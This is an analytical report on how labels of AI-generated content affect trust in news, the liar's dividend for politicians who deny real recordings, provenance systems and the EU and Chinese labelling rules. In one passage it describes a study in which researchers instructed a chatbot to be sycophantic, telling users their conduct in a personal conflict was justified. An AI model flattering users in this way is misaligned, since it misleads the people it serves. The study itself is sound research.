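The numbers are invented, but the same pattern holds for other numbers. The same labels make unlabelled content more credible to people who trust the labelling system and less credible to people who think it misses a lot. The average effect across both groups can be close to zero even though many people have changed their minds.

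People seem to doubt that AI labels are applied correctly. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked participants who had seen only correct labels whether some AI images had gone unlabelled, and 67.3% had that impression, although the researchers had labelled every one. Almost half also thought that some human-made pictures had been labelled by mistake. The team acknowledges that the questions were suggestive, so the results probably overstate the doubt. Still, the extra belief in unlabelled posts would probably have been larger if the same people had been sure that every AI image carried a label.

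The arithmetic implies that complete labelling could make the remaining unlabelled fakes more harmful. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, China has required labels on all AI-generated text, sound, images and video since September 2025, with penalties for removing them and for labelling human work as AI. If such a rule works and people know that it works, the absence of a label becomes better evidence of human authorship. Each fake that escapes labelling would then be more convincing and do more harm, though there would be fewer of them.

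Platforms can reduce the reader's guesswork by labelling authentic content as well. YouTube now adds "Captured with a camera" to a video's description when its Content Credentials confirm its origin. This label resembles the "Verified" label that removed the implied truth effect. But it could shift suspicion onto true material without a certificate, such as a resident's phone video of the closed bridge. None of these experiments on AI labels tested this.

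### Warnings and exposure

Unlike a label on a specific item, a general warning tells people that fakes exist without identifying any. Someone who can't tell real videos from fakes can respond only by doubting everything a little more.

Before generative AI was widely available, experiments with deepfakes (realistic synthetic videos of people) had already found that warnings about fakes made people doubt real videos too. According to Altay and Gilardi's summary of a study by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, informing people about deepfakes made them more likely to think that any video was fake, including real ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe two studies in which warnings likewise raised scepticism about both authentic and fake videos, because viewers could not reliably distinguish them. In the terms of signal detection theory, the warnings changed response bias (how readily viewers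 called a video fake) but not sensitivity (how well they could tell fake videos from real ones).

Campaigns against misinformation have had a similar side effect. Hoes and colleagues tested three strategies, all of which reduced belief in false information but also made people more suspicious of authentic information. Wang and colleagues cite work by Hameleers and by van der Meer and colleagues in which labelling a text as misinformation also reduced trust in unrelated information. This is the opposite of the implied truth effect, although both result from marking some content as false. Participants may have inferred different things about the unmarked content, but the studies also used different material and measures.

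These findings predate today's AI labels, and an AI label is a milder signal than a warning about deception. The neutral introduction to generative AI in the British experiment may have caused slight distrust of the unlabelled article, but the evidence is thin.

Seeing realistic AI videos may have a stronger effect than reading about them. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) studied 100 people in two phases. One group first watched AI-generated videos that were clearly disclosed as such, and the other watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched human-made videos. Those who had first watched AI videos had more doubts about whether the later videos were authentic and were less confident in their judgements. They also reported feeling less socially connected.

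This is a direct example of generalised distrust harming authentic material despite disclosure. It does not show that disclosure caused the harm. The control group saw neither AI videos nor a notice about AI, so the cause could be the videos, the notice or both. A third group that saw the same AI videos without disclosure would separate the two effects, but people in that group might well become even more suspicious if they later learned about the deception.

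The sample was also small, with about 50 people in each group, so the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.56 standard deviations or more, ten times the spillover in the German experiment. The first phase was also unlike most feeds because one group saw AI videos and then only human-made ones. The German study mixed labelled and unlabelled posts, so participants could see that some AI images had labels and might assume that the other posts were real.

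A viewer who has just watched several convincing AI videos has good reason to think such videos are more common than she had assumed. It is sensible for her to doubt the next batch more, unless she believes that any AI videos in it would be labeled. Her doubt still harms accurate information, because the videos in that batch are genuine.

### Could a short experiment detect a slow loss of trust?

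Most of these experiments lasted one session, and the German study took participants about ten minutes. Someone on social media may see labels every day for years. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that they showed participants one article, once, and note that repeated labels may affect people differently.

Small losses that add up would be almost impossible to find in one session. Suppose that a week of seeing AI labels lowers a person's trust in news by 0.01 standard deviations, and that each week's loss adds to the last. After a year, trust would be down by about 0.5 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by Cohen's convention. To have an 80% chance of detecting one week's loss, a researcher comparing two groups would need

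2 × (2.8 / 0.01)² ≈ 157,000 people in each group

The 2023 experiment by Altay and Gilardi had about 400 people per group, enough to detect a gap of roughly 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, or somewhat less because the team also measured trust beforehand. A study that kept two groups in different conditions for the whole year could detect the accumulated loss with about 65 people in each, if few dropped out.

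The assumption that losses accumulate may be wrong. People may get used to labels and stop noticing them, and if so, a short experiment would overstate the lasting effect. The German spillover might also fade, but nobody measured it a week later. Losses could also come suddenly, after a scandal about a convincing fake, rather than gradually.

A short experiment also cannot detect a loss of trust that has already happened to everyone. It compares people who saw labels with people who didn't, so if years of AI videos have lowered trust in both groups, the comparison will not show that decline. National surveys can track the decline, but they can't separate the effect of AI from that of politics, the economy or the news itself. China's labeling rule is little help because it applies to the whole country at once and leaves no comparison group.

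A better test would change what people see in their own feeds. With participants' consent, researchers could use a browser extension to show AI labels to a random half of them for six months and hide the labels from the rest. Every few weeks, both groups would rate the credibility of new unlabelled stories, some true and some false. The labels would be creating implied authenticity if the group that saw them rated both kinds of story higher than the other group did, and generalised distrust if it rated both lower. Researchers would also need to ask participants how many AI items they think the platform fails to label, because that belief may determine which way the ratings move.

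## The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by falsely claiming that real evidence against them is fake. Suppose a resident records a councillor boasting that he steered a bridge repair contract to his brother, and the councillor replies that AI made the recording. If some voters believe him, or become unsure enough to let the matter drop, he keeps support he would otherwise have lost.

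Chesney and Citron (2019), two American law professors, coined the term in *Deep Fakes*, a survey of the harms of realistic synthetic video and audio. They describe two ways for a guilty person to use the technology. He can make a fake that seems to contradict the accusation, but someone may expose it. Or he can denounce the real recording as fake, which takes no technical skill. They argue that the second method works better as the public learns more about deepfakes, since people who know that video can be faked will also doubt real video. If they are right, publishers that honestly label AI content could make it easier for politicians to deny real recordings.

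Two other kinds of doubt resemble the liar's dividend. One is an honest mistake, as when a reader takes a real photograph for an AI image and gains nothing by it. The other is generalised distrust, which arises without anyone lying. This distrust may make the councillor's denial easier to accept, but he gains a liar's dividend only when he uses it to escape blame.

Politicians were dismissing real evidence as fake before generative AI reached the public. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives two examples from 2017. Spain's foreign minister dismissed pictures of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos", and the American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. Researchers studying the dividend therefore have to test whether blaming AI works any better than an ordinary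 lie.

The councillor benefits only if genuine evidence reaches voters, he calls it fake, some voters become uncertain or rally to his side, and he then loses fewer votes or less of his reputation. Voters who rally may still believe the recording and simply like the way he fights back. Researchers could therefore miss a dividend if they measure only belief in the evidence, and they can't tell why support rose if they measure only support.

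### Scandals in print and on video

Schiff and colleagues ran five preregistered survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some read a transcript and others watched a clip of about ten seconds.

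In four of the experiments, the politician then either did not respond or issued one of two rebuttals the researchers had written. The "informational uncertainty" rebuttal stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the "oppositional rallying" rebuttal blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for, and donate money to the politician. The table shows how much each rebuttal raised an index of those answers, in standard deviations, in the two experiments that used both text and video.

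| Experiment | Rebuttal | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021, 2,503 people | Uncertainty | +0.19 | No detectable gain |
| | Rallying | +0.15 | No detectable gain |
| November 2022, 4,432 people | Uncertainty | +0.24 | No detectable gain |
| | Rallying | +0.21 | +0.14 |

Politicians consistently kept more support when they falsely denied a written report of a scandal. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who also read a rebuttal. Schiff and colleagues call an effect of 0.2 medium, but the guideline they cite is for correlations. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two equal-sized groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, which is small by the same guideline, though a single short statement was enough to produce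 it.

In the pooled text experiments, the rallying rebuttal raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people from the opposing party. The team had expected opponents to resist or even punish such claims.

These text results provide little evidence about AI, because the politician called the written story false and misleading, and only the video rebuttals alleged a deepfake. This difference may also explain part of the gap between text and video. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that it is easier to accept that a report is wrong than that somebody fabricated a video. In the 2021 experiment, the gap was barely statistically significant for each rebuttal.

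The evidence on belief is less consistent than the evidence on support. In three of the text experiments, the rebuttals did not detectably change belief in the scandal. The team suspected that its question was ambiguous, because "the story" could mean the scandal or the claim of misinformation. In another experiment in November 2022, the team asked 2,838 people whether the politician "really said" the remark. When the politician stayed silent, 44% believed the remark was real, compared with 36% after the uncertainty rebuttal and 35% after the rallying one. The clearer question is the better measure, but only one experiment used it.

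Schiff and colleagues also tested whether alleging misinformation works better than other responses. In October 2021, they showed 2,996 people a written report of a scandal followed by the uncertainty rebuttal, a plain denial or an apology. The rebuttal raised support by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the apology. The plain denial did not clearly beat the apology, but it did not clearly differ from the rebuttal either. Claiming misinformation may therefore help a politician no more than plain denial always has. Alternatively, public suspicion may now make even plain denials more effective, which no experiment run only in the 2020s can rule out.

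The rebuttals did not detectably lower general trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty rebuttal than after the apology, perhaps because a politician who apologises confirms that the reporting was right.

For ethical reasons, the study used four politicians who had already left office. The dividend could be larger or smaller for a serving councillor, whose supporters have more to defend and whose opponents have firmer opinions. Participants also read the rebuttal right after the scandal, but a real denial may come days later or among a dozen others.

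### A German test with genuine footage

In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel suspected that the weak results for video came from the choice of clips. Participants had found half of the clips in the American experiments somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. In early 2024 the team recruited people through German-language social media and a survey-sharing platform, and analysed answers from 182 of them. The new clips, which few Germans would know, showed two American state politicians, Dade Phelan of Texas and Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring their words in a speech.

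Participants imagined finding the clip on social media alongside a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, the politician's leadership ability and whether the video was technically manipulated.

| Rating | After a deepfake claim | After an apology |
|---|---|---|
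| Leadership, Phelan | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership, Comey | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video manipulated, Phelan | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video manipulated, Comey | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The false claim raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points compared with the apology. This is 20% of the scale's range (interval 14 to 26%), about one standard deviation, and roughly five times the gain from denying a written scandal in the American experiments.

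The German experiment did not test how people rate a politician who stays silent, so the apology may account for much of the gap. Politicians who claimed a deepfake scored about 4, the middle of the scale, which is what people might give a stranger. Those who apologised, and so confirmed that they had been drunk at work, scored about a point lower. The lie explains the whole gap if silent politicians would have scored 3, and none of it if they would have scored 4.

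Schiff and colleagues' results offer a hint, though only for text. The uncertainty rebuttal gained less over an apology (0.10) than over silence (0.17 across experiments), so apologizing for an offensive remark seems to have hurt the politician no more than saying nothing. Slurred speech is different, because illness, medication or tiredness can also cause it. Without a response, viewers would have had to guess the reason, but the apology confirmed that the politician was at fault.

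Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that viewers' suspicion that the video was fake accounted for 0.20 of the 1.22 points, or about a sixth of the effect. The estimate is uncertain because the researchers randomly assigned the politician's response but not the viewers' suspicion, which they measured with a single question. It suggests, though, that most of the effect had another cause, and the damage from the apology is an obvious candidate.

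More strikingly, the apology did little to reassure participants that the footage was real. After reading that Phelan had admitted everything, they still rated his genuine video 4.09 on average for manipulation, where 4 meant "undecided". The question followed a definition of deepfakes, which may have made them more suspicious. Even so, if people remain undecided about a real recording after its subject has confirmed it, a denial would probably persuade many of them that it was fake.

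### Whether video still protects against denial

The two teams got conflicting results from the same tactic. Grohmann and colleagues used the uncertainty strategy, which had failed against video in both of the American experiments that tried it. Chance can't explain the conflict. In November 2022, about 700 people in each group watched a clip, enough to make a gain of more than about 0.2 standard deviations over staying silent very unlikely, so a dividend of one standard deviation would have been obvious.

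Opinion may have changed between the experiments. In February 2021, 22% of Schiff and colleagues' participants had never heard of deepfakes. That had fallen to 8% by the November 2022 experiment, in which the rallying rebuttal worked against video for the first time. Image generators had only just become popular then, and ChatGPT had not yet been released. People who took part in a study in 2024 had seen far more convincing fakes, and video tools have improved greatly since. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, people who had just watched AI videos doubted genuine ones more.

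But greater awareness did not make the uncertainty rebuttal work in 2022, even though that rebuttal relies on people knowing that anything might be fake. The rallying rebuttal's success has other possible explanations. The second experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties were strong, and it used a different panel. The German participants had an average age of 30, and 63% were students. They were judging foreign politicians they could never vote for, who spoke a foreign language, in a clip where the offence was in how the politicians spoke, not what they said. Connecticut voters who hear their own representative slurring might be harder to persuade.

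People therefore no longer reliably believe what they see on video, but the size of the liar's dividend for video is unknown. The only gain measured against staying silent is the 0.14 standard deviations from 2022. Grohmann and colleagues suggest adding a group that sees no response. Repeating the experiment now with that group would capture current public attitudes and settle more than either existing study can.

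### Two public cases

In September 2025 President Trump called a video AI-generated after his staff seemed to have confirmed it was real. The video showed someone throwing a bag and a long white object from an upstairs window of the White House. According to Newsday (2025), the press office told several news outlets that the clip showed a contractor doing routine maintenance. Hours later Trump said it had "got to be fake" because the windows were sealed and heavy. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, found the shadows and the movement of the flags consistent with a real recording.

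Trump then described the tactic himself, telling reporters, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." The Star's *Fake news?* (2025) recalls that in 2016 he apologised, "if anyone was offended", for his recorded remarks about touching women without their consent. The article also cites Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, who said that people caught on tape once had to take responsibility for what they had said.

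The window case is a clear example of a subject denying apparently genuine evidence, but it is weaker proof of a dividend. Trump may have honestly believed that the windows could not open, and nobody measured whether the denial changed anyone's opinion of him. The stakes were also low, since throwing out a bag during maintenance is not much of a scandal.

Six months later people made the opposite accusation against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. On 12 March 2026, during the war with Iran, he gave a televised press briefing. Social media users shared a frame in which the light on his palm made him seem to have six fingers, and concluded that he was dead and that Israel was hiding it with an AI double. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026), a report for the news agency AFP, describes one such post on X with nearly five million views.

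Netanyahu tried to disprove the rumour with more footage. On 15 March he posted a video from a coffee shop in which he held up both hands, and more videos followed over the next two days. Doubters objected that his cup stayed full after a sip, that his ears had changed shape and that a ring vanished. Tuquero (2026) reports in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. Nothing in the method suggests that this count excludes posts denying the claim, so it measures attention rather than belief.

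There is good evidence that the café video was real. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, the beams and shelves matched an interior filmed in September 2025, and GetReal Security, a detection company that Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI in the picture or the sound.

This case is better evidence of how hard it has become for an honest person to prove that a recording is real than of the liar's dividend, though it is often cited as an example of the latter. Netanyahu was the target of the false claim, not its author. Genuine footage showed that he was alive, and other people called it fake. Some of them had something to gain, such as accounts on X that earn money from engagement, or supporters of Iran, but many were probably just mistaken. Schiff and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty, remarking that politicians who have to rebut actual deepfakes may find no "truth-teller's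 dividend" either.

### Whether AI labels make denial easier

Chesney and Citron's argument implies that labels could help the councillor simply by reminding people that fakes exist. Experiments on deepfake warnings support part of this argument, though those on AI labels found only small and inconsistent effects on unlabelled content. Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues tested whether a labelled feed makes a denial more successful, because neither team showed participants AI labels or varied what they knew about deepfakes.

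A second argument is that when a platform or detection program wrongly marks genuine footage as AI, anyone who wants to deny the footage can cite the mark. Conspiracy theorists did this with the Netanyahu café video, citing a tool that rated it "96.9 percent AI-generated", though other tools reached the opposite conclusion. According to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users on 13 March that the briefing was AI-generated. It cited the six fingers, which fact-checkers had already explained. NDTV's *Israeli PM Netanyahu released a video ordering coffee amid death rumors* reports that Grok called the café video a deepfake two days later.

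A denier can also shop around for a mistake. Suppose that each detection tool wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos and that the councillor tries ten of them on the resident's recording. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would call it fake is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Real tools probably fail on the same blurry or compressed clips, so the true figure would be lower for an ordinary video and higher for a poor one. The councillor needs only one wrong verdict and can leave out the other nine.

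Experiments support part of this argument too. Altay and Gilardi found that labelling human-written headlines as AI-generated reduced belief in them about as much as correctly labelling AI-generated ones, so a wrong label does damage even if nobody exploits it. A denial and a wrong label together would probably do more damage than either alone, because the label looks like independent confirmation of the denial. This is a guess, since their participants saw no denials.

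Undisclosed AI images of real events give people another pretext for denying those events. After a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab in February 2026, an official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack. AFP found that the picture was very likely AI-generated, though the deaths were real. Chopra reports that few people online seemed troubled by this. But anyone who wanted to deny the strike could now point to a picture that was very likely fake.

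The opposing argument is that good labelling would take away the excuse. If a platform caught nearly every fake, voters could reasonably ask the councillor why it had not labelled this one. Suppose the platform wrongly labels 1% of genuine recordings, and a voter initially thinks there is a 20% chance that this recording is fake. The table shows what she should conclude with or without a label, depending on what share of fakes the platform catches.

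| Fakes that the platform labels | Chance of a fake if there is no label | Chance of a fake if there is a label |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 88% |
| 90% | 2% | 96% |

With weak coverage, a missing label hardly helps the resident who made the recording, because the voter's suspicion falls only from 20% to 15%. With strong coverage it falls to 2%, and the denial becomes hard to believe. But better coverage also makes each mistake more harmful. If the platform wrongly labels the recording as AI-generated, a voter who trusts the system should be 96% sure that the councillor is telling the truth. A platform that wants to limit the dividend needs both a high detection rate and a quick way to correct wrong labels.

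Current platforms are closer to the first row, since Indicator found inconsistent labelling on all five it tested. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that users also doubt correct labels. The one encouraging result comes from the German Instagram experiment, where participants believed authentic photographs slightly more when some AI images carried labels. The experiment didn't test whether this gain would hold if someone called the photographs fake.

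A direct test would combine the existing designs. Researchers could show people a feed with or without AI labels, then a genuine video of a politician who either says nothing or calls it a deepfake, and compare how much the politician gains from the denial in each feed. The difference would probably be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, they would need about 3,100 people in each of the four groups, or 12,500 in all, which is most of the total number of participants in Schiff and colleagues' five experiments.

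### Marking what is genuine

Publishers can also mark authentic material, either instead of marking AI material or in addition to it. The best-known technical system comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose standard underlies Content Credentials. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record of the file's origin and history. If someone alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches and software can report the change.

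A cryptographic provenance record has limits as evidence against someone who denies that a recording is real. It can show that a particular device or organisation signed the file, but not that the scene was unstaged. Many websites strip these records on upload, and screenshots do not carry them. Kusters and colleagues list cryptographic provenance among the techniques that are still unreliable. Chesney and Citron predicted in 2019 that authentication systems would be of limited use until the dominant platforms adopted one, and perhaps required it for posting.

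The usefulness of a record also depends on who holds the camera. Netanyahu's office could have attached one to the café video, but people who thought the Israeli government was faking his appearances would hardly have accepted the government's signature. A signature the camera added as it filmed would have been harder to dismiss. The resident's phone may not sign its recordings, and the councillor could cite the missing signature as a reason to doubt this one.

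Labeling something as made by people is easier, but the effects were modest in two experiments. The "no AI" notice in the Trusting News experiment did not visibly raise confidence in the outlet, and the agency credit in Adena and colleagues' study only slightly reduced suspicion of a real photograph. Such labels might help more after someone has cast doubt on an item, but neither experiment tested this.

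More elaborate displays can mislead readers. In a laboratory study with 32 participants, Kusters and colleagues tested a text notice, a chatbot and two timelines of the editorial process as ways of showing how much people and AI had each contributed to an article. A timeline organised by role made articles written mostly by people seem more AI-made than they were. A timeline organised by task made the human contribution to articles written mostly by AI seem larger. The study measured impressions of who did the work, not belief in the articles, but a newsroom that publishes a detailed record to prove its work is human could give evidence to someone who wants to dismiss an accurate story as AI-made.

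Some direct evidence supports third-party fact-checking. In one of their text experiments, Schiff and colleagues added a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim of misinformation, and the politician's gain in support disappeared. But that gain had been only 0.08 standard deviations and of borderline significance, so there was little to remove. Participants also read the fact-check straight after the lie. In March 2026 the explanations of Netanyahu's fingers came quickly too, but far fewer people seem to have paid attention to them than to the rumour.

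Chesney and Citron also considered a more drastic form of proof, a commercial alibi service that would record a client's life continuously so that he could disprove any fabricated video. The log could also expose a false denial, because the councillor's own record would show what he had said. They warned that the service would destroy the privacy of the client and everyone who came near him.

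## Whether defenders should use and disclose generative AI

An editor who knows about the disclosure penalty might decide that her newsroom should not use generative AI at all. The argument for that decision makes five claims:

1. The audience will learn that AI helped make a message.
2. This knowledge will lower belief in the message even when it is true.
3. People who believe the message less will also be less persuaded by it, learn less from it or act on it less.
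4. The loss will exceed what AI adds in quality, speed and reach.
5. Nothing cheaper than giving up AI would prevent the loss.

The conclusion depends on all five claims, so it fails for any use of AI where one of them is false. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. The editor may still have reasons to avoid AI that don't depend on how audiences react to labels, such as its factual mistakes.

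### Whether the audience will learn about the AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required publishers in the European Union to tell audiences about some uses of AI. Any organisation that uses AI in its professional work has to disclose deepfakes, which the law defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. It also has to label AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform people about matters of public interest. One example in the guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July is a newspaper website's AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. An AI-drafted story about the Mill Street bridge would therefore fall under the rule.

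AI-generated text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. A grammar check is not enough, even if another AI system has already edited the text. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs the text off, the exemption no longer applies. So a weather institute has to label an AI storm warning that it posts without review, but a civil protection agency doesn't have to label one that an official approved first.

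In the EU, defenders who check what they publish can therefore use AI for text without telling readers. Editorial review does not exempt deepfakes, so a newspaper that clones its podcast presenters' voices has to disclose this even if an editor carefully checked the script. The disclosure must come no later than the audience's first exposure, and the publisher should repeat it if listeners are likely to join late.

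Because of the exemption, and apart from some police uses, EU law requires publishers to label AI-generated text only if nobody has properly reviewed it or nobody takes responsibility for it. Few readers probably know this, but those who did would be right to trust labelled text less. To them, a newsroom that voluntarily put a bare "AI-generated" label on a carefully edited story would look like a website that publishes unreviewed AI output.

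A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Those that have not signed must prove that their own methods are adequate. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies that sign can rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the text exemption. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

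Another part of Article 50 may make it harder to keep AI use undisclosed. AI companies must put machine-readable marks in their systems' output so that software can detect it. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. AI companies that sign the code also commit to offering a detection tool. If the mark survived editing, a reader could therefore discover that AI had drafted a story that the newspaper had no duty to label.

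China's rules are broader. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes. They require hidden labels in the file data and, for many services, visible ones too. Platforms check each upload and then display one of three notices:

- If the file data contains a hidden label, the notice tells users that the content is AI-generated.
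- If only the person posting declares it, the notice tells them that it might be.
- If the platform itself detects traces of AI, the notice tells them that it is suspected to be.

Anyone who publishes AI content on a platform has to declare it, and the measures don't exempt text that a person has reviewed. A user can ask an AI company for a copy without the visible label, but the company must first explain the user's duties and then keep a record for at least six months. Some companies have gone beyond a notice on the screen. Zhipu AI's chatbot, Qingyan, adds a disclaimer to text that users copy, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

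Whether the audience learns about the AI therefore depends on the country and the medium. In China, publishers must declare an AI-drafted story, and in the EU they must disclose a cloned voice but not an edited text. Where no law applies, publishers can choose not to disclose, but someone else may reveal that they used AI. Even when a label is displayed, people may not realize that AI was used. In an experiment by Adena and colleagues, only about half of the participants identified an AI image when the line beneath it named DALL·E.

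### Whether doubt reduces persuasion, learning and action

Disclosing AI authorship lowers belief in true messages, by 2 to 5% of the scale in the largest news experiments, although explaining that a journalist did most of the work can remove the loss. Belief is partly the goal of a news report, so even a small drop matters there, because a reader who doubts a true story is less well informed whatever she does next. For other messages, a drop this small matters only if it changes something besides belief.

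How much a label changes what people do depends on how many of them are only just confident enough to act. Suppose 1,000 drivers read that the bridge is closed, and each takes a detour if at least 60% sure it is. If their confidence is spread evenly between 40 and 100%, 667 take the detour. If a label lowers everyone's confidence by 4 points, the drivers who were between 60 and 64% sure drop below 60%, and only 600 take the detour, a tenth fewer. But if everyone starts at 70% or more, the same label changes no one's route.

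Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested persuasion directly. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans to read a message that took a side on one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the team corrected its factual errors. One group saw a label crediting an expert AI model, another saw a label crediting a human policy expert, and a third saw no label. Participants rated their support for the policy position from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

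Support moved by 9.74 points on average. The table shows how the AI label changed that shift.

| Comparison | Difference in persuasion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label or no label | +0.11 points | −1.73 to +1.96 |
| AI label or human expert label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to +0.80 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Most people believed the labels, including 94.6% of those who saw the AI label and 89.3% of those who saw the human one. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the combined figure as 92%. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

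The intervals are wide enough that the AI label could plausibly have reduced persuasion by up to 1.73 points compared with no label, or about 18% of the total shift, and by up to about 30% compared with a human expert label. When the team excluded people who did not believe their label, the gap between AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, close to statistical significance. Older participants also responded worse to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points, so health agencies and election officials with older audiences should not assume that the average applies to them.

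Two features of the study probably favoured a null result. The label credited an "expert" AI, which may have offset some distrust. The messages also used evidence and expert support, and Gallegos and colleagues suggest that such arguments persuade people whatever their source. However, the team chose policies on which few people had settled opinions, to make any effect of the label easier to detect. In their survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) cite contrasting work by Teigen and colleagues, in which labelling political arguments as AI-generated could make them less persuasive.

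A study of flattering chatbots also suggests that people can think less of an AI system without resisting its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the user's conduct as justified. Some people saw no banner, some saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", and others saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, with or without a statement about the harm this does.

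The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measure. The warnings lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and made it seem less objective. But participants remained about as sure they had been in the right and were no more willing to repair the relationship.

Ibrahim and colleagues read this as a gap between what people think of an AI system and how much it influences them. Such a gap would make warnings less effective at protecting users, but it would help defenders who disclose AI use in accurate messages. The evidence for the gap is weaker than it looks, because the simpler warning may have reduced people's certainty that they were right by as much as 0.19 standard deviations, which would match the loss of trust. The plain notice was also a weak test of disclosure in news, because people who open a chatbot presumably know that it is AI, while newspaper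 readers usually assume that a person wrote the story.

Experiments on conspiracy theories show that AI can change firmly held beliefs even when people know it is AI. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that people believed a conspiracy theory less after discussing it with a system they knew was AI. The researchers had described the AI as neutral, but Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues also worked when people thought the AI was human. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on people deferring to a supposedly neutral AI.

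*Just the Facts* (2026) reports that larger falls in belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy, both in analyses of what the AI wrote and in participants' accounts. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots work despite being perceived as AI, not because of it. A health agency could therefore disclose that its chatbot is AI, lose some credibility, and still correct false beliefs.

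These dialogues give people many reasons to change their minds, which a headline or a short post does not. Where a message contains little evidence, readers have to rely more on what they think of the source, so a label may matter more. Three studies of short messages and videos fit this idea:

- In the CDC experiment on public health posts, an early AI notice lowered scores on a factual quiz by about three percentage points.
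- In the Chinese experiment on cancer screening, people were less inclined to act on advice from a digital avatar than from the real person.
- In the experiment on political attacks against journalism, crediting a fact-check to AI made it no more effective than crediting it to a person.

Disclosure may also reduce credibility more if people think the AI takes sides. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who received the stronger of two treatments rated the model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their own opinions. An election office that names a particular chatbot in its notice could therefore become associated with that product's political reputation.

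### Better text against a lower rating

Even if disclosure costs some belief, clearer writing may earn it back. In the 2023 experiment by Altay and Gilardi, unlabelled ChatGPT headlines scored 0.23 points higher for accuracy than the originals on a six-point scale, and a label cost them 0.21 points. Compared with the human original, a labelled AI headline therefore scores

0.23 − 0.21 = +0.02 points

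This is 0.4% of the scale's range. Both figures are uncertain, and if their errors were independent, the true result could range from a loss of 0.13 points to a gain of 0.17. The next table keeps the quality gain at 0.23 and varies the reduction caused by the label. The reduction of 0.12 comes from the same team's 2024 experiment, and 0.33 is the top of the interval from 2023.

| Publisher's choice | Cost of the label | Result compared with a human headline |
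|---|---|---|
| AI headline, no label | 0 | +0.23 |
| AI headline, labelled, 2024 penalty | 0.12 | +0.11 |
| AI headline, labelled, 2023 penalty | 0.21 | +0.02 |
| AI headline, labelled, highest plausible penalty | 0.33 | −0.10 |

On these figures, the loss is about as likely as not to exceed the gain for a labelled headline. But the 0.23 points measure only how accurate headlines seemed, and they combine true stories with false ones. A tool that makes both more believable does not help readers tell them apart. People were also no more willing to share the AI headlines.

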